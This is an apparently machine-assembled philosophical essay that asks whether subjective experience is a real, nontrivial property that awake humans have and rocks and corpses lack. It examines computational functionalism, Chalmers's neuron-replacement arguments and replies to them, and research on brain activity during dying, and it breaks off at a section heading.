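# Whether subjective experience can be a nontrivial property that rocks and dead humans lack

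## The question and the terms it needs

Subjective experience is what a person has when she sees a colour, feels a headache or dreams. There is something it is like to be her at that moment. Philosophers of mind also call this phenomenal consciousness. Nearly everyone believes that awake humans have it and that rocks and dead bodies lack it. One might infer from this belief that experience is a real property that distinguishes some things from others, and that it belongs to the computations a system carries out. How far the belief supports these claims depends on what kind of property experience is, and on whether anyone can state a rule for which things have it.

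Such a rule, or criterion, has to cover every physical system, but three objects are enough to begin testing one: a woman who is awake, her body an hour after her death, and a rock of about her weight. On the common view, the dead body and the rock both lack experience, though they test a criterion in different ways.

The rock differs from the woman in chemistry, internal structure, origin and behaviour, so almost any feature of hers will distinguish her from it. A theorist who proposed proteins, cells or a nervous system as the mark of experience would exclude the rock. But the proposal would also include her body an hour after death, when it still consists of nearly the same atoms and its neurons still lie and connect largely as they did in life. If the body has no experience, then having proteins, cells or a human brain is not enough for experience, and the search narrows to the comparatively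 few things that changed when she died.

The rock example also helps identify criteria that are too broad. A rock looks inert, but its atoms vibrate, it warms and cools, and it passes through a vast number of distinct physical states every second. A criterion that requires only complicated change, or only states that someone can match to the steps of a program, may therefore include rocks.

Classifying all three objects correctly is still a weak test. Having a pulse passes, since the woman has one and the body and the rock do not. But some patients live with a mechanical pump that moves their blood in a continuous stream, and they walk and talk even though a doctor may find no pulse.

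### What counts as experience

The usual formula for subjective experience comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. He wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". Nagel explains in a footnote that the phrase refers to how things are for the subject himself, not to resemblance. He assumes that bats, which find their way by sonar, have experience, and argues that humans can form only a schematic idea of what that experience is like. So the fact that nobody can imagine what it is like to be a rock does not by itself show that there is nothing it is like to be one.

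Nagel's formula helps only readers who already have some grasp of the idea. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to convey it through examples, as one might teach a child the word "furniture" by pointing to tables and chairs as furniture and to doors and sinks as things that aren't. His positive examples are sights and sounds, mental images, vivid emotions, conscious thoughts and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and the brain's reaction to a picture shown for a few milliseconds and then masked by another display. Experience is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. Dreams are a positive example, so experience is not the same as being awake. The woman in the test case is awake only so that nobody will dispute that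 she has experience, since most people think dreamless sleep contains none.

Schwitzgebel draws his negative examples from the lives of people who have experiences. There are good reasons not to include rocks and corpses. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, adopts the same kind of definition for an inquiry into which beings merit moral concern. He remarks that a rock is an obvious negative example for most people but not for panpsychists, who hold that all matter has experience or something that combines to produce it. He therefore ties the definition to the negative examples that people contest least. Schwitzgebel also wants a concept that leaves a person free to wonder whether her stream of experience could survive her bodily death, though someone who believes that it does can still hold that the corpse feels nothing. The belief that rocks and corpses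 lack experience is widely shared, but the meaning of the word "experience" does not guarantee that it is true.

### Nontrivial and substantive properties

A nontrivial property is one that some things have and other things lack. Experience would be trivial if everything had it or if nothing did. Keith Frankish, the philosopher Schwitzgebel was replying to, defends the second possibility, arguing that phenomenal consciousness does not really exist.

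There are many nontrivial properties between these extremes. The metaphysician David Lewis held that for any set of objects there is a property of belonging to that set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). The three test objects, the awake woman, the body and the rock, form 2³ = 8 sets. One set contains all three objects and one contains none, which leaves six nontrivial properties, and exactly one of these belongs to the woman alone. If we add *N* further objects, 2^*N* sets include the woman and leave out the body and the rock, and so agree with the common verdict on the three test objects. With ten further objects, 1,024 different properties fit that verdict equally well.

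Most nontrivial properties that rocks and dead humans lack are useless because they group things arbitrarily. One example is the property of being either a living human or a teaspoon. The woman has it, while her corpse and the rock lack it. The property is nontrivial, clearly defined, and gives the expected answer in all three cases, but living humans and teaspoons have nothing in common that would explain why they belong together. A doctor who learns that one living human needs oxygen has learned something about other living humans but nothing about teaspoons.

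A substantive property is a nontrivial property whose instances share something real, beyond being on the same list. Metaphysicians draw a similar line between natural properties and arbitrary or "gerrymandered" ones. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate Lewis's version with being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. In the usage they describe, naturalness comes in degrees, with the perfectly natural properties at the limit. Some philosophers think that talk of naturalness has harmed metaphysics.

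A property can be "substantive" without being perfectly natural, which is Lewis's upper limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis gave physics a central role in finding the perfectly natural properties. But one can think experience is more than a list of cases without expecting it to be a fundamental physical magnitude. Schwitzgebel's requirement is closer to what the question needs. He concedes that his definition would fail if his positive examples "had nothing important in common and were only a hodgepodge". He also warns readers against contrived alternatives such as being conscious and within 30 miles of Earth's surface, a property that fits all his examples but that nobody has in mind.

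The common belief that rocks and corpses lack experience bears directly only on whether experience is nontrivial, which is a weaker notion than being substantive. If a living woman has experience and a rock lacks it, then experience is nontrivial. Whether it is also substantive depends on whether the things that have it form a group more like living humans or more like living humans and teaspoons together. Agreeing on more things that lack experience can't settle this without some account of what the things that have it share.

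### Computation and its implementation

What they share may be a computation. Mathematicians define computing machines by their states and the rules for passing between them, whatever the machines are made of. The finite-state automaton is among the simplest. It has a finite set of states and a rule for which state follows each. For example, an automaton with two states, A and B, where A leads to B and B leads to A, runs ABABAB without end if it starts in A. This automaton has no inputs, but others do. A lamp with a single push-button corresponds to an automaton with the states *on* and *off* that receives either a press or no press at each step. Two states and two inputs make four combinations, so a table with four entries, each giving the next state, specifies the machine.

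A mapping connects a physical system to an abstract computation by assigning the system's physical states to the computation's states. For the lamp, it would assign a glowing bulb to *on* and a dark bulb to *off*. A physical system implements a computation when it actually carries the computation out, which requires at least that its changes of state match the computation's rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, starts with a condition for automata without inputs. There must be a mapping *f* from physical states to formal states such that, whenever the system is in a physical state *p*, this causes it to enter a physical state *q*, where the automaton's rules lead from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*). He then strengthens the condition, and philosophers still disagree about how strong it should be.

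Implementing a computation is also different from being something a computer can simulate. A meteorologist can model a storm on a computer without supposing that the storm computes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks, rivers and planetary systems, whose behaviour scientists may well be able to model step by step.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for experience, whatever the material. Chalmers states the general principle for minds, which is that anything that implements an automaton of a certain class has a mind. Muehlhauser assumes a version of the view for experience but leaves open which kind of information processing is sufficient. Nagel, by contrast, denied that any system of functional states could capture experience, because one could ascribe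 the same states to a robot that behaved like a person and felt nothing, though he allowed that such a robot might turn out to be impossible. In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini conclude that consciousness probably needs physical qualities that no computational description includes. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book, finds this part of their argument slightly hasty.

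Functionalism, as defined here, holds only that the right computation is sufficient for experience. It follows that the woman has experience if her brain carries out that computation, but nothing follows about whether the rock or a corpse has it. To rule them out, a functionalist must also claim that they don't carry out the right computation and that nothing other than computation could give them experience.

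### Three ways for a criterion to be arbitrary

A criterion can leave some choices to the person applying it. If two people can apply the same criterion to the same object and reach opposite answers because they chose differently, the answer partly reflects those choices. For criteria of experience, the choices concern the mapping, the grain and the threshold.

The encyclopedia entry on physical computation uses a rock to show how freely physical states can be mapped to computational ones. The rock lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If *T* and *T*+2 are assigned to the digit 0, and *T*+1 and *T*+3 to the digit 1, the rock has run through 0101, just as a two-state automaton would. If *T* and *T*+1 are assigned to 0 and the other two temperatures to 1, it has run through 0011. Four temperatures and two digits allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, one for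 each string of four binary digits. The rock supplied only four different temperatures, and the pattern came from whoever chose the assignment. Hilary Putnam used this kind of freedom in a general proof in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because, if it succeeds, implementing a computation does not distinguish any physical system from another. A computational criterion can exclude the rock only if it restricts which mappings count.

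Grain is the level of detail, and the boundary, at which someone describes a system. Chalmers expects the brain to implement many different automata, depending on which part of it one considers and in how much detail. At the coarsest level, the woman, her corpse and the rock are all alike, because every system implements the automaton that has one state and stays in it. At the level of single molecules, all three are full of motion. The woman stands out only at some levels in between, and a criterion has to specify which of them counts. It also has to specify a boundary, because one can describe the woman's brain, her whole body, or her body together with the chair she is sitting in. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, was willing to count as things all the "gerrymandered wholes and undemarcated parts" that the most permissive theory of parts and wholes allows. Anyone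 who accepts all of these has many candidates for experience wherever there is one person.

The threshold is the amount of some graded quantity above which a system is said to have experience. If a measure scores the rock at 0, the corpse at 2 and the awake woman at 100, any threshold from 2 up to just below 100 gives the expected verdict on all three. But a bee that scores 30 would have experience under a threshold of 20 and none under a threshold of 40, and we can't use the other three cases to choose between those thresholds. Muehlhauser suspects that even if we fully understood consciousness, we would find no clear line between beings with some experience and beings with none. If he is right, any exact threshold would be a choice made by whoever set it.

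Judging a criterion of experience therefore requires checking what it implies about the woman, the corpse and the rock, and how much freedom it leaves in choosing the mapping, the grain and the threshold. Panpsychists can dispute the claim that the rock lacks experience, so attributing experience to the rock counts against a criterion but does not refute it outright. Free choice is a problem even when a criterion gives all the expected answers, because a theorist who can adjust the mapping or move the threshold until the corpse and the rock are excluded could have reached the same answers with almost any criterion.

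## From excluding rocks and corpses to a property of computations

No single author seems to defend the whole inference from the belief about rocks and corpses to a claim about computation. Each step has its defenders, though, and the steps fit together as follows:

1. I have experience.
2. Rocks and corpses have none.
3. So experience is a nontrivial property.
4. Physical facts fix which things have experience.
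5. A living human and a corpse consist of the same matter, so the difference between them lies in the organisation or activity of that matter.
6. The material that carries the organisation is irrelevant.
7. So experience is a substantive property of computations.

The "I" in step 1 is whoever is going through the argument, since each person knows about her own experience without inferring it. Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, but step 3 establishes very little, since being either a living human or a teaspoon is also a nontrivial property. Steps 4 to 6 still have to show that experience is more than an arbitrary list and that it has something to do with computation.

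### The evidence about rocks and corpses

The main reasons people can give for believing step 2 are that rocks and corpses are unlike us in the ways that matter, that they don't behave or speak as if they felt anything, and that a rock has no brain.

The argument from likeness starts from a single case, one's own. It works well for other awake people, who resemble the person making the argument in body, behaviour and origin. A rock hardly resembles that person, so the argument gives no reason to ascribe experience to it, but this alone is not a reason to deny that it has experience. A corpse is a harder case because it is anatomically much closer to a living person than a bat is, so the argument needs to specify which resemblances count.

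Behaviour might provide a general principle to support our judgements about which things are conscious. Roelofs and Buchanan (2018), in *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, note that rocks don't move by themselves, pursue goals or learn from the past. They ask why such behaviour should be evidence of experience. The usual answer is that the things we think are conscious behave this way and the things we think are not conscious don't. So the principle gets its support from the judgements it is meant to support. Roelofs and Buchanan conclude that these judgements cohere well but that the whole set rests on intuition.

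Bayes's rule shows how much an object's silence is worth as evidence. The odds that it has experience, once we have seen it do nothing, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

P(silence | experience) / P(silence | no experience).

A healthy woman in a lively conversation is unlikely to stay totally silent if she is conscious, so her silence would be evidence that she isn't. A rock has no muscles, nerves or mouth, so it would be silent whether or not it was conscious. The ratio is therefore 1, and the rock's silence doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter* (2019) similarly argues that the failure to observe consciousness in a rock is no evidence against panpsychists, because they never predicted that anyone would observe it.

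We have better evidence that a corpse lacks experience than that a rock does, although a corpse's failure to report experience is no more informative than a rock's. People who lose consciousness under anaesthetic usually wake with nothing to report from that interval, and death stops far more of the brain's activity than an anaesthetic does. This assumes that people who remember nothing felt nothing, which is plausible, but nobody can check it directly.

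The lack of a brain is the most scientific of the three reasons. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, points out that removing a person's cortex, with its 16 billion neurons, eliminates consciousness, while removing the cerebellum, with about 69 billion, hardly affects it. Such findings show what human experience depends on, but not that everything with experience needs a cortex. A defender of the seven-step argument can't claim that it does, because step 6 makes the material irrelevant. She has to say instead that the rock contains nothing *organised* like a working brain, which already relies on the view of experience that the argument was supposed to establish.

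Roelofs and Buchanan go further and argue that intuitions denying experience are generally unreliable, even though intuitions ascribing it are generally sound. They suggest that people recognise in others only the kinds of experience they know from their own lives, such as pain, attention or desire, and judge something conscious only after recognising a particular state of this kind. If both claims are true, a being whose experiences were completely unfamiliar would seem to have none. This weakens the case that a rock lacks experience, but it gives no reason to think that a rock has any. Roelofs and Buchanan don't reject these intuitions entirely. We use the same ability to judge that a rock feels nothing and that a friend who has fallen and is crying is in pain, and they think that anyone who dismissed it entirely would have to doubt that other people have minds.

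### Whether a theory may contradict step 2

If the evidence for step 2 is mostly intuition, it matters whether a good theory could overturn that intuition. The computer scientist Aaronson thinks it could not. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he counts "A rock is not conscious" among the paradigm cases that give the word "conscious" its meaning. He compares a theory that contradicts those cases to a faulty thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* adds that, because nobody can measure consciousness directly, agreement with common sense on the clear cases is "basically the only test available to us".

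Aaronson was criticising integrated information theory, Tononi's proposal that a system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure exceeds that of its parts. The theory implies that some simple grids of logic gates are conscious. Tononi replied that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth, and that a theory should be tested against established facts about the brain, not intuitions. Aaronson noticed that one of those facts was that the cerebellum is not conscious, though it might have experiences that the rest of the brain has no access to. If Tononi can treat it as settled that the cerebellum has no experience, Aaronson argues, others can do the same for a grid of logic gates.

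This is a good reply to Tononi, but it doesn't show that the word "consciousness" excludes rocks by definition. Roelofs and Buchanan think that a person can define consciousness by attending to her own states and meaning "having states like this". On that definition, the rock only helps to explain the word. A teacher might explain "square" by pointing to one square on a screen and then to several places where the pupil sees none. The pupil would still understand the word if those places turned out to contain faint squares. The comparison with heat also works much better for the positive cases. A theory that denied experience to awake people would no longer be about consciousness, but one that granted a little experience to rocks might only be surprising. Aaronson allows for this, since he asks a theory to show that rocks are not conscious "or are hardly conscious".

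Making step 2 a fixed requirement would also create a problem for the argument. If rocks lack experience by definition, step 3 follows from that definition, which leaves open whether any real property fits it. Treating step 2 as a strong but fallible intuition avoids this problem, but then the conclusion is no more certain than the intuition.

### From the corpse to organisation

Step 4, that physical facts fix which things have experience, is weaker than the claim that experience is physical. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, observes that each physicalist theory has a dualist counterpart, in which laws of nature attach non-physical experiences to the same physical patterns. Such dualists can accept step 4, but people who believe that an immaterial soul leaves the body at death can't. The step also has to concern physical facts about the object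 itself at the time, because otherwise the woman and her corpse might differ in experience because of their past or surroundings.

Step 5 uses what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect but one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, then that respect is the cause or part of it. But the woman and her body an hour later differ in many respects. Her heart has stopped, her blood no longer delivers oxygen, her neurons have stopped firing, her cells are losing the chemical gradients they maintained, and she is no longer alive. These changes came more or less together, so the comparison can't single out one as the cause. Most of them are changes in organisation or activity in a broad sense, which makes step 5 plausible. But organisation and activity in this sense include metabolism as well as information processing, and only information processing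 leads towards step 7.

This comparison keeps the matter constant, so it also can't test whether the matter makes a difference. Comparing a ringing bronze bell with the same bell at rest shows that the sound depends on movement, but not that a bell made of wool would ring. Supporting step 6 requires the opposite comparison, which keeps the organisation constant while the material changes.

### Replacing neurons with chips

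Hilary Putnam used the octopus as an example. It has most of its neurons in its arms and a brain laid out quite differently from ours, yet it seems to feel pain, so pain doesn't seem to depend on one physical structure. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that nobody knows whether octopus pain feels like human pain, and that the only reason to think it does is that it plays the same role, which assumes functionalism. Putnam could rely on the weaker claim that the octopus feels something. But octopuses think with neurons too, so the example shows at most that experience doesn't require one particular layout of neurons.

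In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considers whether experience stays the same when a system's material changes. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine how they would behave and are in corresponding states. His principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. He claims this holds under the actual laws of nature, but does not claim that the alternative is inconceivable.

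Many people find the principle absurd when they consider odd examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like the neurons of a brain, and John Searle imagined the same organisation in water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 10¹¹ neurons produce experience, yet they do. He offers two thought experiments to move beyond these competing intuitions.

The first is the fading-qualia argument. Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of Chalmers, has his functional organisation but no experience. Surgeons could in principle turn Chalmers into a system like Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that receive the same electrical and chemical signals and send out the same responses. Every system along the way would have the same functional organisation. Chalmers, at the start of the series, is watching a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow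 uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the other end, does and says the same things but experiences nothing.

Experience must disappear somewhere in between. It might vanish all at once, so that swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, ended a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point. Or experience might fade. An intermediate system, Joe, would then see a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and feel only a mild twinge where Chalmers has a headache. Joe would still exclaim over the bright uniforms, and if belief depends on functional organisation, he would believe what he said. He would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he was feeling. Chalmers finds this implausible too, since clear-thinking conscious beings can generally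 judge their own experiences correctly. He therefore rejects the supposition that led to both outcomes and concludes that Robot has experience.

Searle had described a different patient, who realises in horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. This patient understands what is happening to his experience but cannot express it. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system corresponds to the patient's horror or his new beliefs, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did.

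If the argument works, it also applies when surgeons replace the neurons with tiny people who pass signals. These people could take over one another's tasks until one person did all the work using written records. Chalmers accepts that this system would have experience too, though it would not belong to the person doing the work.

The fading-qualia argument doesn't exclude the possibility that Robot has different experiences from Chalmers, say blue where Chalmers has red. Chalmers uses the dancing-qualia argument against this possibility. He imagines getting from himself to a silicon isomorph who sees blue in ten steps, each replacing another tenth of the brain with chips. If no step made a noticeable difference, red would become blue through ten unnoticeable changes, which he thinks is impossible. He concludes that two neighbouring systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences,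 although at most a tenth of their material differs. He then imagines surgeons installing the second system's extra chips in the first as a backup circuit, with a switch that selects either the chips or the neurons that do the same job.

If experience depends on the material, flipping the switch repeatedly makes an apple on the desk look red, then blue, then red again. But the person notices nothing, even while paying full attention, because the functional organisation stays the same. Chalmers considers this harder to accept than Joe. He adds that the molecules in every brain change constantly while its organisation persists, so if small material differences could alter experience, our own experiences might be changing in this way right now.

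He admits that the argument doesn't exclude shifts too slight to notice, changes at the unattended edge of vision, or differences that depend on a system's speed or history. He finds these possibilities unattractive, and says both arguments make their conclusion plausible but don't prove it.

### Whether the replacement arguments succeed

The dancing-qualia argument has lost some of its standing. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998), a reply in *Minds and Machines*, maintains that the argument equivocates and that nobody can close the resulting gap. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers now considers the fading-qualia argument the stronger of the two.

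In some retellings, the surgeon asks the patient after each operation whether she is still conscious, and her answers are the evidence. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* gives a version of Schwitzgebel's objection that people who doubt that silicon can support experience have no reason to believe a patient who is half silicon. Chalmers relies on the generalisation that rational, conscious beings judge their experiences well, rather than on Joe's answers, which would be the same in any case. But we learned that generalisation only from people with biological brains, so the doubters can ask why it should extend to Joe.

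Mogensen reports a related objection from Block. If Joe's introspection is wrong about everything, it is malfunctioning. Chalmers can't reply that it must be healthy because it is functionally the same as a healthy person's, since the dispute is about whether functional sameness is enough. There are also real patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired. Mogensen suspects that someone could repair the argument here, because Joe's case is clearly bizarre.

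Mogensen's own reply doesn't involve Joe. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern counts as the experience only if it is brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through the operations it is indeterminate whether the patient has his original vivid experience, but certain that he has no other. So he has no faded experience to be wrong about, and one could not truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

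This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that experience has borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept, although Mogensen points out that brain activity and almost every other proposed physical basis for experience have them. The second is that parts of the brain contribute to experience only as parts of the whole. Otherwise the surgeons could replace just the neurons for vision and leave a patient who still hears and smells but, like Joe, is wrong about his own experience when he insists that he sees. Mogensen shows that someone who accepts both assumptions and ties experience to biology can describe the whole series of operations without absurdity, but he doesn't show that silicon systems lack experience.

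Some philosophers think that every vague term has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. They would have to accept that a single neuron can make the difference between having experience and lacking it. Mogensen tries to make this less strange with an analogy. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in fainter and fainter pencil, the sentence fades, but the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise keep its vivid content until it disappears, even as the brain activity that carries it becomes a worse and worse example of its kind.

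Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defend a sudden loss in another way. They imagine that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. Vividness can stay constant at *H* = 0 or where *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2, but the second option exists only if *L* is at least −1/4. Just above that limit, vividness can remain steady at about 0.71. Just below it, vividness sinks to zero, so a tiny loss of neurons ends experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, so the patient would have faded experience for a while.

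A more practical objection is that a chip might not be able to replace a neuron. Neurons communicate through chemicals as well as electrical pulses, and where a chemical arrives on the cell can affect what the cell does. A chip would have to detect each chemical across its surface, work out the effects as fast as a living cell does, and produce new chemicals for its neighbours. According to *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, an engineer who tried to build one might find that only a neuron could do the job. Chalmers replies that in that case no silicon isomorph exists, and his principle, which concerns only isomorphs, is unaffected. This reply saves the principle but not step 6's use of it. If only neurons can have the organisation, then anything with the organisation has experience, but the material still matters in practice.

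### From organisation to computation

Even if Chalmers's arguments succeed completely, a gap remains between steps 6 and 7. The arguments would show that if one system has experience, any other system with the same organisation has it too. As he acknowledges, they don't identify which organisations have experience. These might include both a waking brain's organisation and a completely unrelated one, such as a teaspoon's. A property of organisations can be as arbitrary as a property of objects, so "substantive" in step 7 needs a further argument.

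Attributing experience to computations is a further step. Aides notes in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that Chalmers believes the right kind of computation will possess a mind, not only a chip-for-neuron copy of a brain. An ordinary computer simulating a brain doesn't have one physical part for each neuron. Its processor carries out instructions held in memory. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, hold that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain would experience next to nothing. Cerullo (2015), a critic of their theory, explains in *The Problem with Phi* that they would still ascribe consciousness to an electronic device whose physical connections and dynamics were like the brain's. So one can deny both that experience needs living tissue and that it belongs to computations. Shiller, who is more sympathetic to functionalism, also thinks that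 a computer might have the right organisation but implement it in the wrong way.

### Where people leave the argument

People who reject the conclusion do so at different points:

- Frankish rejects step 1 as the argument intends it, because he denies that phenomenal consciousness is real.
- Panpsychists deny step 2 if they think that rocks inherit experience from their particles, though others among them keep it to the particles and leave the rock out.
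- People who regard the boundary of experience as something we choose deny that step 2 reports a fact that was there to be found.
- Dualists in the tradition of Descartes deny step 4, because they place experience in an immaterial soul.
- Supporters of the "deep continuity thesis", who according to Roelofs and Buchanan find the germ of subjectivity in every living organism, can deny step 5 and say that what the corpse lacks is life.
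- Block, who was a guest on the podcast Mindscape and has long argued that consciousness involves more than the functional side of inputs and outputs, denies step 6, as do others who think that biology contributes something essential.
- Tononi and Koch can accept silicon but not step 7, since they tie experience to a system's physical causal structure and not to the program it runs.
- Searle rejects both step 6 and step 7, and in an exchange between Koch, Tononi and Searle he argues that information exists only relative to a conscious being and so can't explain consciousness.

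## What a dead human lacks: structure, activity or life

So much changed when the woman died that comparing her with her corpse could not identify what experience depends on. But some of these changes take seconds and others take days, and doctors can produce a few of them in patients who later recover. These cases let us ask separately whether the corpse lacks experience because its brain's structure has broken down, because its brain is inactive, because its brain can no longer become active, or because the body is no longer alive.

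### What stops and what lasts

The brain uses 20 to 25% of the body's oxygen and fails quickly without it. In *Between life and death*, Charpier (2023) reviews the stages of this failure. He cites a single study, which he calls unethical, that recorded the immediate effect of stopping blood flow to the brain in conscious people. The experimenters compressed the arteries supplying the brain in prisoners and patients with schizophrenia. Within 5 to 7 seconds the subjects' eyes became fixed and their field of vision narrowed, and about a second later they lost consciousness. Their EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, showed mostly slow waves and was not yet flat.

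According to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, consciousness and EEG activity both disappear within 30 seconds when circulation stops abruptly. Charpier reports that in rats, a burst of fast activity begins 10 to 35 seconds after the oxygen supply stops, slow waves follow, and the EEG goes flat at around 30 to 60 seconds.

Next, each neuron loses the chemical difference between its inside and outside. Pumps in the cell membrane push sodium out and potassium in, and this separation of ions gives a resting neuron the voltage it needs to fire, about −70 millivolts. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy. When ATP falls to 13–18% of its normal level, the ions rush back across the membrane and the voltage settles near −20 millivolts. In rodents, this collapse comes 50 to 120 seconds after oxygen deprivation, according to Charpier. *Similarities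 in the Electrographic Patterns of Delayed Cerebral Infarction and Brain Death* reports that in dying patients it came 13 to 266 seconds after electrical silence. The order of events can vary. *Correlates of Spreading Depolarization, Spreading Depression, and Negative Ultraslow Potential* describes eight rats that died during an experiment. In four, the heart stopped first and the collapse began a median of 181 seconds later, but in the other four the collapse came before the heart stopped.

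The structure of the brain decays much more slowly. *Onset and progression of postmortem histological changes in the central nervous system* reports microscopic changes within an hour in brain tissue from rats kept at room temperature, such as halos around some of the supporting cells. In human tissue, *Optimization of ultrastructural preservation of human brain for transmission electron microscopy* found that the fine tubes inside nerve fibres gradually degrade, while the fibres' insulating sheaths remain visible even after long delays. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, also last well. *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex* describes 50 synapses reconstructed from a dead person's brain, which still showed features that reflect how active a synapse was in life. *Preservation of global synaptic excitatory to inhibitory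 ratio during long postmortem intervals* covers delays of up to 120 hours in rats and 87 hours in tissue from one man, and concludes that the balance between excitatory and inhibitory synapses survives long delays.

Some cells outlive the person too. *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation* reports that human brain cells removed within 8 hours of death can survive in culture for up to 78 days. So an hour after her death, the woman's brain has no electrical activity or working ion gradients, but most of its wiring is in place and some of its cells could still recover.

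### Static structure

If structure alone were enough for experience, anything with the right arrangement of neurons and synapses would have it, including a fresh corpse. The corpse is a counterexample only if we already assume that it feels nothing, but living patients provide a separate test. Surgeons who operate on the aorta sometimes cool a patient to around 20 °C or below, stop her circulation for tens of minutes, and then warm her up again. Cooling this deep can make the EEG completely flat. Patients usually wake with their memories but with nothing to report from the time when their EEG was flat. If they felt nothing during that time, as we assume of patients under anaesthetic, then an intact structure isn't enough for experience. Integrated information theory conflicts with this conclusion, since it implies that an inactive cortex could have experience.

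These patients' memories survived, which fits the view of some neuroscientists, reported in *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections store long-term memory. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* explains that people who preserve dead brains with chemicals hope to keep this information intact. They could succeed completely without the preserved brain ever feeling anything. A brain's structure may determine whose experiences it would have if it worked, but whether it is having any must depend on something else.

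### Ongoing activity

Electrical activity in the brain is the obvious candidate, since the awake woman has it and the rock and the corpse don't. It also fits the case of the cooled patient, whose brain shows no such activity and who seems to feel nothing.

But brain activity alone is too broad a criterion for experience. The brain remains active in dreamless sleep and under ordinary anaesthesia, and the people who fainted when experimenters compressed their arteries still had large EEG waves while unconscious. Charpier thinks a dying person probably loses consciousness for good before her brain activity stops. Only some kinds of activity can be enough, and it is hard to say which. Slow waves are common in people who have fainted, but some patients with an abnormal breathing rhythm stay conscious while having them. Researchers have also tried to measure how complex the activity is.

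Fast brain activity, known as gamma, is one proposed marker of consciousness, so recordings of it in dying patients have attracted attention. *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) analysed the EEGs of four comatose patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. All four were at or near the bottom of the standard coma scale. In two of them, gamma activity rose sharply within seconds of the ventilator being removed, by between 2 and 391 times in the four brain regions compared. Communication in the gamma range also increased within a region at the back of the brain that some researchers consider essential for consciousness, and between that region and the front of the brain. Gamma activity did not rise in the other two.

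In earlier work on sleep, activity in the same region predicted what people had been dreaming about, and researchers could wake them to ask. None of Xu's patients survived, so nobody could ask whether they experienced anything during the surge. Xu and colleagues say that their findings suggest conscious processing but don't demonstrate it, and that the surge may be a side effect of dying. Both patients who showed it had a history of seizures. The EEG showed no seizure in their last hours, but scalp electrodes can miss one in a small area deep in the brain. Movement during the removal of the ventilator probably exaggerated the surge in one patient. Muscle signals contributed to it in the other, but a smaller surge remained after the researchers removed those signals from the data.

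*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes an earlier recording, from a single 87-year-old patient, that shows how misleading the measurements can be. After cardiac arrest, the absolute amount of gamma activity fell, but its share of the total rose, only because other activity fell even more.

Xu and colleagues were partly trying to explain near-death experiences, which 10 to 20% of cardiac arrest survivors report. These reports don't show that a silent brain can have experiences, because the experiences may happen in the seconds before the EEG goes flat or during recovery. Even if the gamma surge involves vivid experience, it happens within minutes of the heart stopping, so it gives no reason to think that the woman's body feels anything an hour later.

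### Capacity for activity

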